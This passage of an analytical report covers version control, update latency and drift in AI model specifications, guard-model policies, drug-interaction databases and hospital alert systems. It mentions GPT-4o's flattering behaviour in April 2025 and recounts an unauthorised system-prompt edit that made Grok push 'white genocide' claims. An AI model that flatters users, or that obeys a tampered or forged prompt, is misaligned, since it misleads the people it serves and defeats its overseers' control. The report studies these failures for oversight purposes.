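According to the same note, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz found that this guidance included two former user-level sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", although parts of them survive elsewhere. He objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Readers who disagree with him may still want to know that the section was removed.

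Diffs can also help readers avoid mistaking a reorganisation for a larger change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported the release as a rewrite. Mowshowitz, who worked from a full comparison of the two texts, found the new edition philosophically and practically similar to the old one, though OpenAI had moved many passages. A simple diff shows a moved paragraph as one deletion and one addition, which can make real changes harder to spot. OpenAI's source text has tags that link passages to their test prompts. If those tags stay the same between editions, they could help a reader find passages that have moved.

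### Which edition applies to which model

Because models learn the Spec in training, a new edition doesn't immediately change existing models. The October 2025 edition tells a model to follow "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on" and to ignore earlier, later or alternative versions. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a user could paste in an old or forged edition and argue that it applied.

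Several editions of the Spec can also be in force on the same day, one for each generation of models. If an agent deleted someone's files on 30 October 2026, the edition published the day before would probably be the wrong one to judge it by. An investigator would need to know which edition OpenAI had used to train that model. OpenAI's notes on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, don't mention an edition. A line naming the edition in each model's release notes would fix this, although it would not prove that the model had learned the text. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

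A model's public name may not identify the version in use either. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The update applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those who had not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model that ChatGPT can switch to when they reach their GPT-6 message limit. Two people using GPT-6 that evening could have had different versions, and a subscriber who reached the limit could have used both.

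### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. It published the first version in May 2023 as a list of short principles. In January 2026 it replaced this with a much longer document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the company's reasoning. Like the Model Spec, the 2026 text is in the public domain, and Anthropic said it expected to keep revising it.

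Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. This difference affects how useful a diff is. OpenAI labels each section of the Spec with an authority level, so a diff clearly shows when a section's authority is lowered. Anthropic's constitution is mostly continuous argument, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, so a shift in priorities might appear only as a few reworded sentences. Readers would have to decide whether the new wording requires different behaviour. A diff between the constitution's 2023 and 2026 versions would be almost useless, because hardly any text carried over.

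Anthropic's record is helpful on two points. It names the 2026 constitution's main authors, though an author is not necessarily the person who approves a release. It also states that the document covers Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A version record needs to state its scope like this, because otherwise a user of a specialised model might quote rules that never applied to that model.

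### The unauthorised change to Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person, but said that they had circumvented its code review process and that the change violated its policies.

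The statement gives a fairly precise time, so xAI presumably had some record of edits. It also had a review process, but its software evidently accepted a prompt that had not been through it. A stronger control would make the deployment software reject any prompt that a second person had not approved.

xAI promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could see and comment on every change
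- add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock

Publishing the prompt gives outsiders a readable history, but they cannot easily confirm that the bot is using the published version. An employee who can bypass review may be able to bypass publication too. The promised measures also didn't prevent another failure. In July 2025 xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been active for 16 hours. It may well have passed review, since a second reader can approve a harmful change without foreseeing its effects.

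### Testing a release before it takes effect

To catch harmful changes that reviewers miss, a team can run a new release on real traffic before its decisions take effect. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for the guard model that checks its customer-facing agents. Each agent has a policy of four lists: kinds of user request to allow, kinds of user request to block, kinds of reply to allow, and kinds of reply to block. This is policy-as-prompt, with one general-purpose model applying every agent's lists.

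Uber keeps the lists that people edit separate from the ones in use. Activating a policy copies its lists into a snapshot, and later edits don't affect that copy. An update then goes through these steps:

1. Staff clone the current lists and edit the clone.
2. They test it on clear-cut cases, on attacks and on a sample of real traffic. The examples that prompted the edit can't count towards passing.
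3. An independent reviewer approves it.
4. The new snapshot runs in shadow mode, which means that it judges a sample of live messages without affecting users. Staff compare its decisions with those of the active policy.
5. It starts making real decisions for a limited share of traffic.
6. If nothing goes wrong, it becomes the active policy. Otherwise staff stop the rollout, and the previous snapshot stays in place or comes back.

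The same snapshot goes through the last three steps, so the policy that staff tested is the one that users eventually meet.

Pal and colleagues also used the same guard model throughout to measure how much the lists matter on their own test set, which covers four kinds of agent, such as banking and travel assistants.

| Policy | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed requests and replies | 9.9% | 3.7% |
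| Same list after one round of rewording | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Reworded list plus a blocklist | 2.0% | 8.2% |

One round of rewording roughly halved the number of messages the guard wrongly let through. Adding a blocklist more than halved it again, but also more than doubled the number of legitimate messages blocked. A customer who complained about a blocked request might therefore have been subject to a different policy from the one in force a week earlier, and a log that recorded only the model's name would not show the change.

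Shadow mode has limits. When the new and old policies disagree, either could be wrong, and Pal and colleagues insist that people judge such cases independently before anyone counts them as errors. Shadow mode can also miss rare problems. Suppose that an edit changes the decision on one message in 10,000, and the shadow test covers 5,000 messages. The chance that the test contains none of the affected messages is

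(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.61

so this test would more likely than not miss the change altogether. Uber reports that in live use the guard wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%. Those figures describe the system as a whole, and they don't show how much the staged rollout contributes.

Uber's snapshots may also omit the contents of the company's central blocklist of common attacks. Every agent's policy refers to this list, so an entry added once applies everywhere, which is convenient in an emergency. But if a snapshot contains only a reference to the list, the list can change while the policy's version number stays the same. An investigator would then need the list's version as well.

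### Going back

OpenAI's release notes describe two reversals, one much slower than the other. In June 2025 the company withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, meant to improve the length of answers, less than a week after releasing it, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on some questions, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The second case concerned quality more than safety, but it shows that being able to reverse a change is of little use until someone notices the problem.

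Restoring an earlier version can also do harm. If a hospital restored last month's drug interaction data to remove one faulty entry, it would lose every warning the curator had added since. Correcting the faulty entry in a new release is usually safer for a database. A policy prompt is easier to restore whole, because it is short enough for someone to read both versions and see what they would lose.

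### How many versions can coexist

Suppose that over a year a service's suppliers issue 12 database releases, 6 policy versions and 4 model snapshots. If each customer can pin each component separately, the number of possible combinations is

12 × 6 × 4 = 288

A supplier that wanted to test every combination its customers might be running would have to test 288 systems.

A single deployment goes through far fewer. If it starts with the oldest version of everything, changes one component at a time and never goes back, it can make at most 11 database changes, 5 policy changes and 3 model changes. Counting the state it started in, the total is

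1 + 11 + 5 + 3 = 20

Skipping a release reduces this number, and each rollback adds another period to the history.

Twenty states may sound easy to reconstruct later from the suppliers' release dates. But the deployer may not have adopted releases in the order they came out. The 19 changes can happen in

19! / (11! × 5! × 3!) = 4,232,592

different orders, and each order takes the system through a different sequence of states. The three published lists of releases cannot show which order occurred. A deployer can remove the uncertainty by recording 19 adoption dates, which is a very small amount of work.

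During a limited rollout, some users get the old policy and others the new one. Adoption dates alone don't show which policy applied to a particular decision, so each decision needs its own record of the policy version used.

### What a log entry needs

For a service like Utah's, an entry that would let someone reconstruct a decision might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | What it would establish |
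|---|---|---|
| Time and case number | 3 November 2026, 14:02 UTC, case 48213 | Which decision this was |
| Model snapshot | renewal-model, 15 September | Which weights produced the answer |
| Policy version and hash | Refill rules 6, hash 9c41… | The exact wording that the model received |
| Database release | Interactions, 28 October | Which warnings existed |
| Patient information | Takes apixaban, started ibuprofen last week | What the agent knew |
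| Query and result | Apixaban with ibuprofen: one warning, "major" | Whether the agent checked, and what came back |
| Integration settings | Version 31, passes on "major" only | Whether software removed a warning |
| Rollout group | New policy, enforcing | Whether this policy decided the case |
| Output and final action | Refer to physician; physician renewed | Who made the final decision |

Leaving out a row can put the blame in the wrong place. If the database returned a "moderate" warning and the integrator's settings removed it, a log without the settings would make it look as if the model had ignored the warning. If the log lacked the query, nobody could tell whether the database had no entry or the agent had never checked.

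The entry has to include the model's output because running the case again may not reproduce it. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and providers retire old snapshots. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and planned to retire it from most of ChatGPT on 23 December that year.

A complete log is also a collection of sensitive information. Uber's routine records include the decision, the agent, the policy version and the outcome, but not what the user wrote. Staff keep a sample of the content for debugging, with personal details removed where possible, and delete it after a set period. This is reasonable for an agent that books rides, though it means Uber often can tell which policy blocked a message but can't find out why. A prescription service has a stronger case for keeping everything, and it already has to protect medical records.

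Several companies may hold parts of the same record. First Databank's server could log the query and the database release, while Doctronic would have the prompt, the settings and the patient's answers. Matching these entries by time and drug names could be unreliable, because the companies' clocks may differ by a few seconds and thousands of patients could ask about the same two drugs. If Doctronic sent a random request number with each query and both companies stored it, they could match their entries without First Databank learning who the patient was.

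## How long a correction takes to change behaviour

Update latency is the time between a change in the facts or rules and the matching change in a system's behaviour. Pinning a system to one release lengthens this delay. Good records let an investigator establish which release a system was using, but a hospital that keeps them can still be relying on month-old warnings.

### Adding up the delay

Update latency is the sum of five parts:

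*L* = *D* + *R* + *P* + *A* + *E*

- Detection (*D*) is the time until the curator learns of the change.
- Review (*R*) is the time until the curator approves a new or corrected entry.
- Publication (*P*) is the wait for the next release.
- Adoption (*A*) is the wait until the deployed system imports that release.
- Effect (*E*) is the time until the system's outputs change. An engineer may have to clear stored results, or retrain the model if the rule is in its weights.

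Publication and adoption often follow a timetable. If a curator issues a release every *T* days, an entry that the editors approve an hour before a release waits an hour, while one they approve an hour after it waits almost *T* days. If approvals fall at random in the cycle, the average wait is *T*/2 and the longest is *T*. The same goes for a hospital that imports new data on a fixed schedule.

In an invented example, the curator learns of a new drug interaction immediately and the system uses new data as soon as it arrives, so *D* and *E* are zero.

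| Days | Monthly release, monthly import | Weekly release, daily import |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 14 | 14 |
| Average wait for the release | 15 | 3.5 |
| Average wait for the import | 15 | 0.5 |
| **Average total** | **44** | **18** |
| Longest total | 74 | 22 |

Suppose the system checks a patient for whom the new entry would change the result once every five days. Under the monthly arrangement, it would check an average of 8.8 such patients without giving the warning, compared with 3.6 under the faster one.

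The 15-day average for a monthly import assumes that the hospital chose its import date without considering the curator's release schedule. If it imports the day after each release, the wait is always one day and the average total falls to 30 days. If it imports the day before, the wait is 29 days and the total rises to 58, so changing the import date could save four weeks.

An agent that queries the curator's own server through MCP doesn't have to wait for an import, as long as the server runs the latest release. In the example, this reduces the total to 17.5 days, hardly better than a daily import, and the agent's operator can no longer test a release before it takes effect. No update schedule helps a patient whose prescription the service renewed the day before the warning arrived, unless somebody reruns the check on past renewals.

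Short-lived hazards need much faster updates. Addresses stay on the Internet Watch Foundation's list for about ten days on average, so a provider that imported the list weekly would both start and stop blocking a typical page three and a half days late. It would miss some addresses entirely because they were added and removed between imports. Phishing pages, which imitate a bank's or shop's login page to steal passwords, can disappear even sooner. If one stays up for 24 hours and a curator lists it immediately, a browser that imports the list daily will still fail to block it for half of that time on average. With hourly imports, that would fall to about 2%.

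### Whether to skip review

Review takes 14 of the 44 days in the monthly arrangement and 14 of the 18 in the faster one. In the faster arrangement, more frequent imports could save at most another half day on average, so a curator who wanted to go much faster would have to shorten or skip review. Skipping it would cut the average from 18 days to four and prevent 2.8 missed warnings for every entry that turns out to be right.

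Few missed warnings would lead to harm. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the clinicians were already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant to the patient. At that rate, 2.8 missed warnings would include an average of about 0.25 that needed action. The figure for a new interaction could well be higher, since clinicians are less likely to be managing a risk they have not heard of.

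Skipping review also lets mistakes through. Suppose that a missed warning does ten times as much harm as a false one, and that a mistake which nobody reviewed stays in the database for a year. At 0.2 relevant checks a day, a false warning would then appear 73 times, which is as bad as 7.3 missed warnings. If a share *f* of unreviewed warnings is wrong, skipping review does more good than harm when

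2.8(1 − *f*) > 7.3*f*

This holds as long as fewer than about 28% of the new entries are wrong.

Skipping review is harder to justify for deletions. Removing a false warning 14 days sooner spares clinicians 2.8 false alarms, which count as only 0.28 missed warnings on the same scale, while removing a real warning by mistake hides it 73 times. Skipping review would therefore do more good than harm only if fewer than about 0.4% of deletions were wrong. The inputs are guesses, and the asymmetry disappears if false entries do as much harm as missing ones, as they might on a blocklist that cuts off lawful websites. For drug warnings, though, it seems reasonable to add entries more quickly than to remove them.

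A curator could also publish an urgent warning at once, mark it as provisional and finish the review afterwards. In the example, a mistake would then last about two weeks instead of a year. The calculation counts each false warning separately and so leaves out alert fatigue, which is a reason to distrust its result that this approach has almost no downside. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) lists alert fatigue among the potential harms of software that advises clinicians. A steady stream of provisional warnings could make all other warnings less effective, so provisional warnings should probably be rare.

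### Measured delays in drug safety

Studies of real delays measure from different starting points, which greatly affects their results. *Has risk management plan system influenced the speed of package insert revisions* (2024) examined Japanese revisions from April 2003 to March 2023 and measured the time from the drug's first approval to the regulator's notice. That interval includes any years before anyone knew about the reaction, so a long interval does not mean the regulator was slow.

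The 2016 review *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* measured the time from the first reported reaction to a drug's first withdrawal. The median was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Regulators did not act faster on reactions that were discovered sooner after launch. These figures are historical, and withdrawing a drug is a much bigger step than adding a warning.

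Warnings have sometimes followed the evidence more quickly. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* (2020) looked at very serious drug reactions identified between 1997 and 2019. The first papers describing them appeared a median of 7.5 years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug. Of the 13 warnings that followed, six came in the same year as the first paper and four in the year after. Most of the delay for these drugs was in detecting the reaction, and a faster release schedule would not have shortened that. The warning figures may overstate the regulator's speed, because they exclude reactions that never led to a warning.

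Three older cases show a further gap, between the FDA's first public advisory and the revised label. The dates come from *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2015):

| Drug and reaction | US launch | First advisory | Label revised | Advisory to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 | 5 months |
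| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 | 2 months |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 | 3 months |

Three drugs are too few to establish a typical delay, and these are side effects of single drugs, not interactions. But the choice of which documents to watch still matters, because in these cases an editor who waited for the label would have started two to five months later than one who acted on the advisory. *Dynamic enhancement of drug product labels* (2013) points out that labels can also lag behind published research. Clinicians who rely on a separate drug reference may miss the same findings if its editors do.

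The FDA has since shortened one of these waits. It used to update its database of safety-related label changes once a month; the database goes back to January 2016 (FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview*). The agency says it can now post a change almost as soon as it approves it (MedShadow's *FDA Speeds Up Availability of New Drug Safety Information*). By the half-interval rule, that saves about 15 days on average.

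The faster schedule works only while updates keep arriving. On another occasion, MedShadow reported that the database had gone more than 20 days without an update. The person who noticed the gap normally saw an update at least every four days or so. If updates arrived at random with an average gap of four days, the chance that any given gap would exceed 20 days would be e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7%. An integrator could use the same arithmetic to set an alarm for when a source stops updating, since software that receives no new entries has no other way to distinguish a month with nothing to report from a broken feed.

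*Drug interaction alerts are posing problems* (Pharmacist's Letter, September 1997) gave 5 to 12 months as the time a recognised drug interaction took to reach a pharmacy's computer. It did not explain how it reached this figure, and some vendors now issue releases weekly, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Hospitals then had to install what they received. In *Comparison of clinical knowledge management capabilities* (2011), Sittig, Wright and colleagues surveyed nine companies that sold electronic health records and four institutions that had built their own. They asked how often each updated its clinical content, such as alert logic and standard sets of orders. One company updated every two weeks, two updated once a year, and three said their schedule was irregular. The others said how they delivered updates, such as over the web, but not how often. Among the institutions,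 Intermountain Health Care in Utah made weekly updates and larger quarterly ones.

An annual update schedule delays a correction by an additional six months on average and by up to a year. Most of the companies also bundled content updates with software upgrades, so a hospital that postponed an upgrade would have postponed the clinical content too. The survey is 15 years old, and many of the companies bought their drug data from suppliers such as First Databank, which may have followed a separate schedule. But the same problem could easily recur in AI products if a vendor ships new safety rules only with a new model, because customers would have to take both or neither.

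Measuring the current delay would not be hard. The FDA dates its label changes and drug-data vendors date their releases, so a researcher with access to both could record when each new interaction first appears in each vendor's database. A hospital's import log would show when the hospital loaded the update. The researcher could then separate the curator's delay from the hospital's, which the older figures don't do.

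### When reports outrun reviewers

The worked example allowed 14 days to review each entry, regardless of how many arrived. In practice, review slows when reports arrive faster than staff can assess them, as has happened at the main public catalogues of software vulnerabilities.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw a shared identifier. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, then adds details such as a severity score and the products affected, a step called enrichment. Coding agents can consult these catalogues before adding a software library to a project. An agent told to reject any library with a high-severity flaw needs both the identifier and the score.

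In April 2025, the non-profit MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme came within about a day of lapsing, which threatened the supply of identifiers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which funds the programme, then extended the contract. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, calls the episode a "contracting fiasco" and describes a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would write CISA's role into law. The amendment would make the responsibility clearer, but Congress would still have to provide the money. If the programme had stopped, agents could have kept querying the old entries without getting an error, while new flaws accumulated without a common identifier.

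The NVD lacks the capacity to keep up with submissions, and a backlog began to build in early 2024. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). Submissions had risen by more than 260% in recent years (eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*). NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on 15 April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*).

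On the same day NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. It still lists every vulnerability, but it now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which attackers are known to have used
- flaws that affect US federal systems
- flaws in software that the government has designated as critical

NIST marks the rest "Not Scheduled". It gave the same label to its backlog from before 1 March 2026, but may return to older entries that meet the criteria if resources allow (VPN Central's *NIST shifts NVD to a risk-based model as CVE volume keeps climbing*). The backlog contained no known exploited flaws because NIST had always handled those first.

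By mid-November 2026 the year's total had passed 100,000, as Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported. A rough calculation shows what would have happened under the old policy. Let λ be the number of new vulnerabilities a day and μ the number that staff can enrich. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog after *t* days is

*B* = (λ − μ)*t*

and a new entry at the back of the queue waits *B*/μ days. From 1 January to 15 November, λ averaged about 313. At the pace of 2025, μ would have been about 115. The backlog would have grown by almost 200 a day to about 63,000, and a flaw reported in mid-November would have waited around 550 days for its score. That leaves out the backlog NIST already had. To keep up, the agency would have needed to work 2.7 times as fast as in its best year.

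In those conditions, it's hard to fault NIST for setting priorities. Sorting entries by risk keeps the wait short for the flaws that matter most to the government, but leaves the others waiting indefinitely. A coding agent's user may have different priorities. If a small open-source library doesn't count as critical or run on a federal system, a flaw in it would get priority only after attackers had started to exploit the flaw.

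Suppose the integrator's software tells the agent only about flaws that score 7 or more out of 10. It would leave out a flaw with no score, and the agent would install the library as if no flaw existed. The "Not Scheduled" label distinguishes an entry that nobody has assessed from one that NIST considers minor, but this helps only if the integrator passes the label on. It would be safer for the software to treat a flaw with no score as one of unknown severity, and to check another source or ask a person. Even with a score, the agent needs more information. Abdullahi argues that security teams should also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how much damage an attack would do to the business.

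Both agencies are now trying to change the system. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD for vulnerability research that uses AI (Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, replied that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to the wider CVE system. In September CISA set out a framework for better CVE data (Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). Better data at submission would help directly, because central reviewers have less work to do on a complete entry. AI could also draft the enrichment, but someone would have to check enough of the drafts to know how often they were wrong.

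### Rules that a developer has to train in

A drug warning can take effect as soon as a system imports it, but a new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has to reach the models through training, so most of its delay is in *E*.

OpenAI says it usually aims to write the Spec "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present". That describes how far the writers try to look ahead. It is not a measurement of how long models take to catch up, and OpenAI warns that training may lag behind updates to the text. It also gives three other reasons why its models do not fully reflect the Spec:

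- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.
- No training process can cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

Waiting for the next model solves the problem only if lag is the cause. If a model breaks a rule that OpenAI wrote two years ago, the cause is probably one of the other three.

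OpenAI's own tests roughly indicate the size of the gap. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of AI models, covering 225 specific clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
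| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Some of the rise comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model, scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking, which suggests that this lag doesn't explain most of the failures. The difference is only about 12 conversations and could be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking was also grading its own answers and may have favoured them. The test covers simple, everyday text requests, so it is weak evidence about agents or about users who try to trick the model.

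The test would measure lag more directly if OpenAI graded each model against both the edition it was trained on and the current one. If a model complied with 90% of the older edition and 84% of the newer, six points of its 16-point shortfall on the newer edition would come from changes in the rules, and the other ten from existing failures.

When OpenAI published the edition of 29 October 2026, it said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and that it was testing new training methods to teach the values in it, as Constantin reported. The new edition may also make the lag between text and behaviour harder to see. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. A tester can check whether a model has learned a new rule about deleting files by asking it to delete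 some, but there is no comparably short test for whether it has learned to give more weight to human agency.

The text itself also arrives at uneven intervals. OpenAI's main releases between 12 September 2025 and 29 October 2026 came 45, 52, 243 and 72 days apart. If the need for a new rule arises at a random moment, the average wait for the next edition is

Σ*T*² / (2Σ*T*) = 68,962 / 824 ≈ 84 days

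If the same number of releases had been evenly spaced, 103 days apart, the average wait would have been about 52 days. Irregular schedules make the average wait longer because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. OpenAI can publish early when a problem is urgent, so 84 days probably overstates the wait for the most important changes.

Keeping older models in service adds further delay. OpenAI planned to keep its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of ChatGPT until 23 December. Unless OpenAI retrained it before then, users would have spent 55 days using a model not trained on the October edition. A developer who has pinned an old snapshot could wait even longer.

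For urgent changes, a company can put a temporary rule outside the model's weights, in a system prompt or a guard model, until the model can be retrained. OpenAI already does something similar with the policies it gives Safety Reasoner. Once the next model is trained, someone has to remember to remove the temporary rule, or at least check that it still agrees with what that model has learned.

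## How safety knowledge and the systems using it drift apart

Update latency is the delay before a change already on its way from the source reaches the system. Drift is a mismatch that persists or grows because nobody has begun to correct it, often because nobody has noticed it. A hospital that imports its drug data monthly, for example, will receive a new interaction warning within weeks, and would receive it sooner with weekly imports. But if one of its existing alerts has stopped working without anyone noticing, the alert could stay broken for years under either schedule.

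Drift comes in four kinds:

| What changes | What stays the same | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The entry or rule | An isolation alert after a hospital group ended universal masking |
| An identifier | The rule that searches for it | A thyroid-test alert after a drug got a new code |
| One copy of a rule | The other copy | Alerts that worked in a hospital's test system but failed in its live one |
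| The model | The text it is meant to follow | GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 |

Machine-learning engineers usually use "drift" more narrowly. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 paper, defines dataset drift as a change over time in the statistical distribution of a model's inputs, such as laboratory values that shift when a hospital buys new instruments. This kind of drift can affect even a system that uses no external safety knowledge.

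### The world changes and the entry does not

At Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, an alert tells staff when a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023, staff began overriding it much more often. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that a technical group reviewed the alert's triggers and found no logical error and no change to the live system. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes. One was that Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time and now required masks only around high-risk patients, while the alert had stayed the same.

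Somebody has to revisit old rules to prevent this drift, but hospitals tend to put their effort into new ones. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. Staff there usually run a new alert silently for a few weeks to see when it would fire, but it gets much less attention after it goes live. The one information systems employee interviewed said the team had "probably slacked a bit" on reviewing alerts already in use. After the hospital revised its policy on contrast dye for scans, comparing the existing alerts with the new policy took months.

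### An identifier changes and the rule stops matching

The best-documented case of drift comes from the same hospital. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, can damage the thyroid, so the hospital's record system had a rule that suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a test in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 someone changed that code to 7099 in the drug dictionary, but nobody updated the rule.

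Patients who were already taking amiodarone when the code changed kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. It failed only for people who started the drug after the change. Those patients would not have triggered it until they had taken the drug for a year, so there was nothing to notice for the first 12 months. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as old patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them.

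Adam Wright discovered the problem by accident in February 2013, more than three years after the change, according to *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016). He was demonstrating the system and chose this alert as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the alert the next day.

The team estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a linear model to daily alert counts from before and after the fault. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. None of the loss can have occurred in the first year, so an average of about 40% of alerts must have been missing after that. One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was smaller. The study did not establish whether any of them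 was harmed.

Wright and colleagues then surveyed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospital software, about malfunctions in their decision support. Of the 29 who answered, 27 had seen at least one, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed changes to codes or data fields, and the same number blamed upgrades of the record system. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey is good evidence that Brigham was not unusual, but it can't give a rate for hospitals in general, because the respondents were volunteers and officers who had seen malfunctions were probably more likely to reply.

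### Nine malfunctions involving medication routes

A rule can also fail because its identifier is too broad. Many drugs come in several forms, and a list that names only the ingredient includes all of them. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects nine malfunctions of this general type from several American health systems.

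In three of them, a warning failed to appear when it should have. Timolol, for example, is a beta-blocker, a class of heart drug, but patients with glaucoma take it as eye drops. At several organisations, an alert recommending beta-blockers for heart patients did not appear for people using the drops, because the software counted them as already treated. In the other six, the software flagged patients it should have left out. One alert called for blood monitoring for patients on cyclosporine, which is necessary when transplant patients swallow the drug but not when someone uses it in eye drops. A recruitment tool for a study of blood-pressure drugs selected people using minoxidil for hair loss.

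Most of these lists were probably wrong from the day someone wrote them, so their errors are design mistakes more than drift. The exception involves varenicline, which was a pill to help people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any drug on its list of smoking treatments. The list was right until a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2021, entered the drug database. The spray's ingredient put it on the list too, so smokers using it stopped triggering the alert, even though nobody had edited the rule.

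Another of the nine alerts failed because it did check the route. It was meant to warn about duplicate treatment with anticoagulants, but someone had set the software to ignore duplicates given by different routes, so it missed patients who were getting one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection. Wright and colleagues recommend deciding drug by drug whether a rule should check the route.

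### What carries over to AI agents

These studies examined rule-based software, which fires an alert when a code in the patient's record matches a code in the rule. A language model doesn't depend on matching codes, so an agent that reads "cyclosporine eye drops" in a record may well infer that blood monitoring is unnecessary. None of the studies tested such an agent.

When an agent asks a drug database about amiodarone by name, software on the server or in the integrator's system still has to convert that name into a code. If the code is out of date, the query can return nothing, and the agent will have no more information than the old alert had.

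Agents also depend more on outside services, which have failed in this way before. At Brigham, a drug classification service stopped identifying any drugs as antiplatelets, including aspirin, after a server restart. For 19 days, an alert recommended antiplatelet drugs for heart patients already taking them, and it fired about 69,600 more times than it should have. Users began to complain almost immediately.

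If agents replace human users, the biggest loss may be those complaints. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites and found that users had reported 37 of them. A physician who gets a reminder to order a mammogram for a baby boy, as happened at Brigham after a software upgrade, will call the help desk. An agent might just disregard the reminder, which avoids a needless mammogram but leaves the fault in place for everyone else. Developers could reduce this loss by giving agents a way to report results that make no sense and having a person read the reports.

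### One copy departs from another

Hospitals usually keep at least three copies of their alert rules: one for development, one for testing and one in the live system. Seven of the 68 malfunctions arose when staff moved rules between them. An analyst might transfer a rule to the live system but not the list of drugs it depends on. Some organisations had to rebuild every rule by hand in each system, which often produced discrepancies. Some also prohibited testing in the live system, so they could not directly check that a rule that had passed its tests still worked there.

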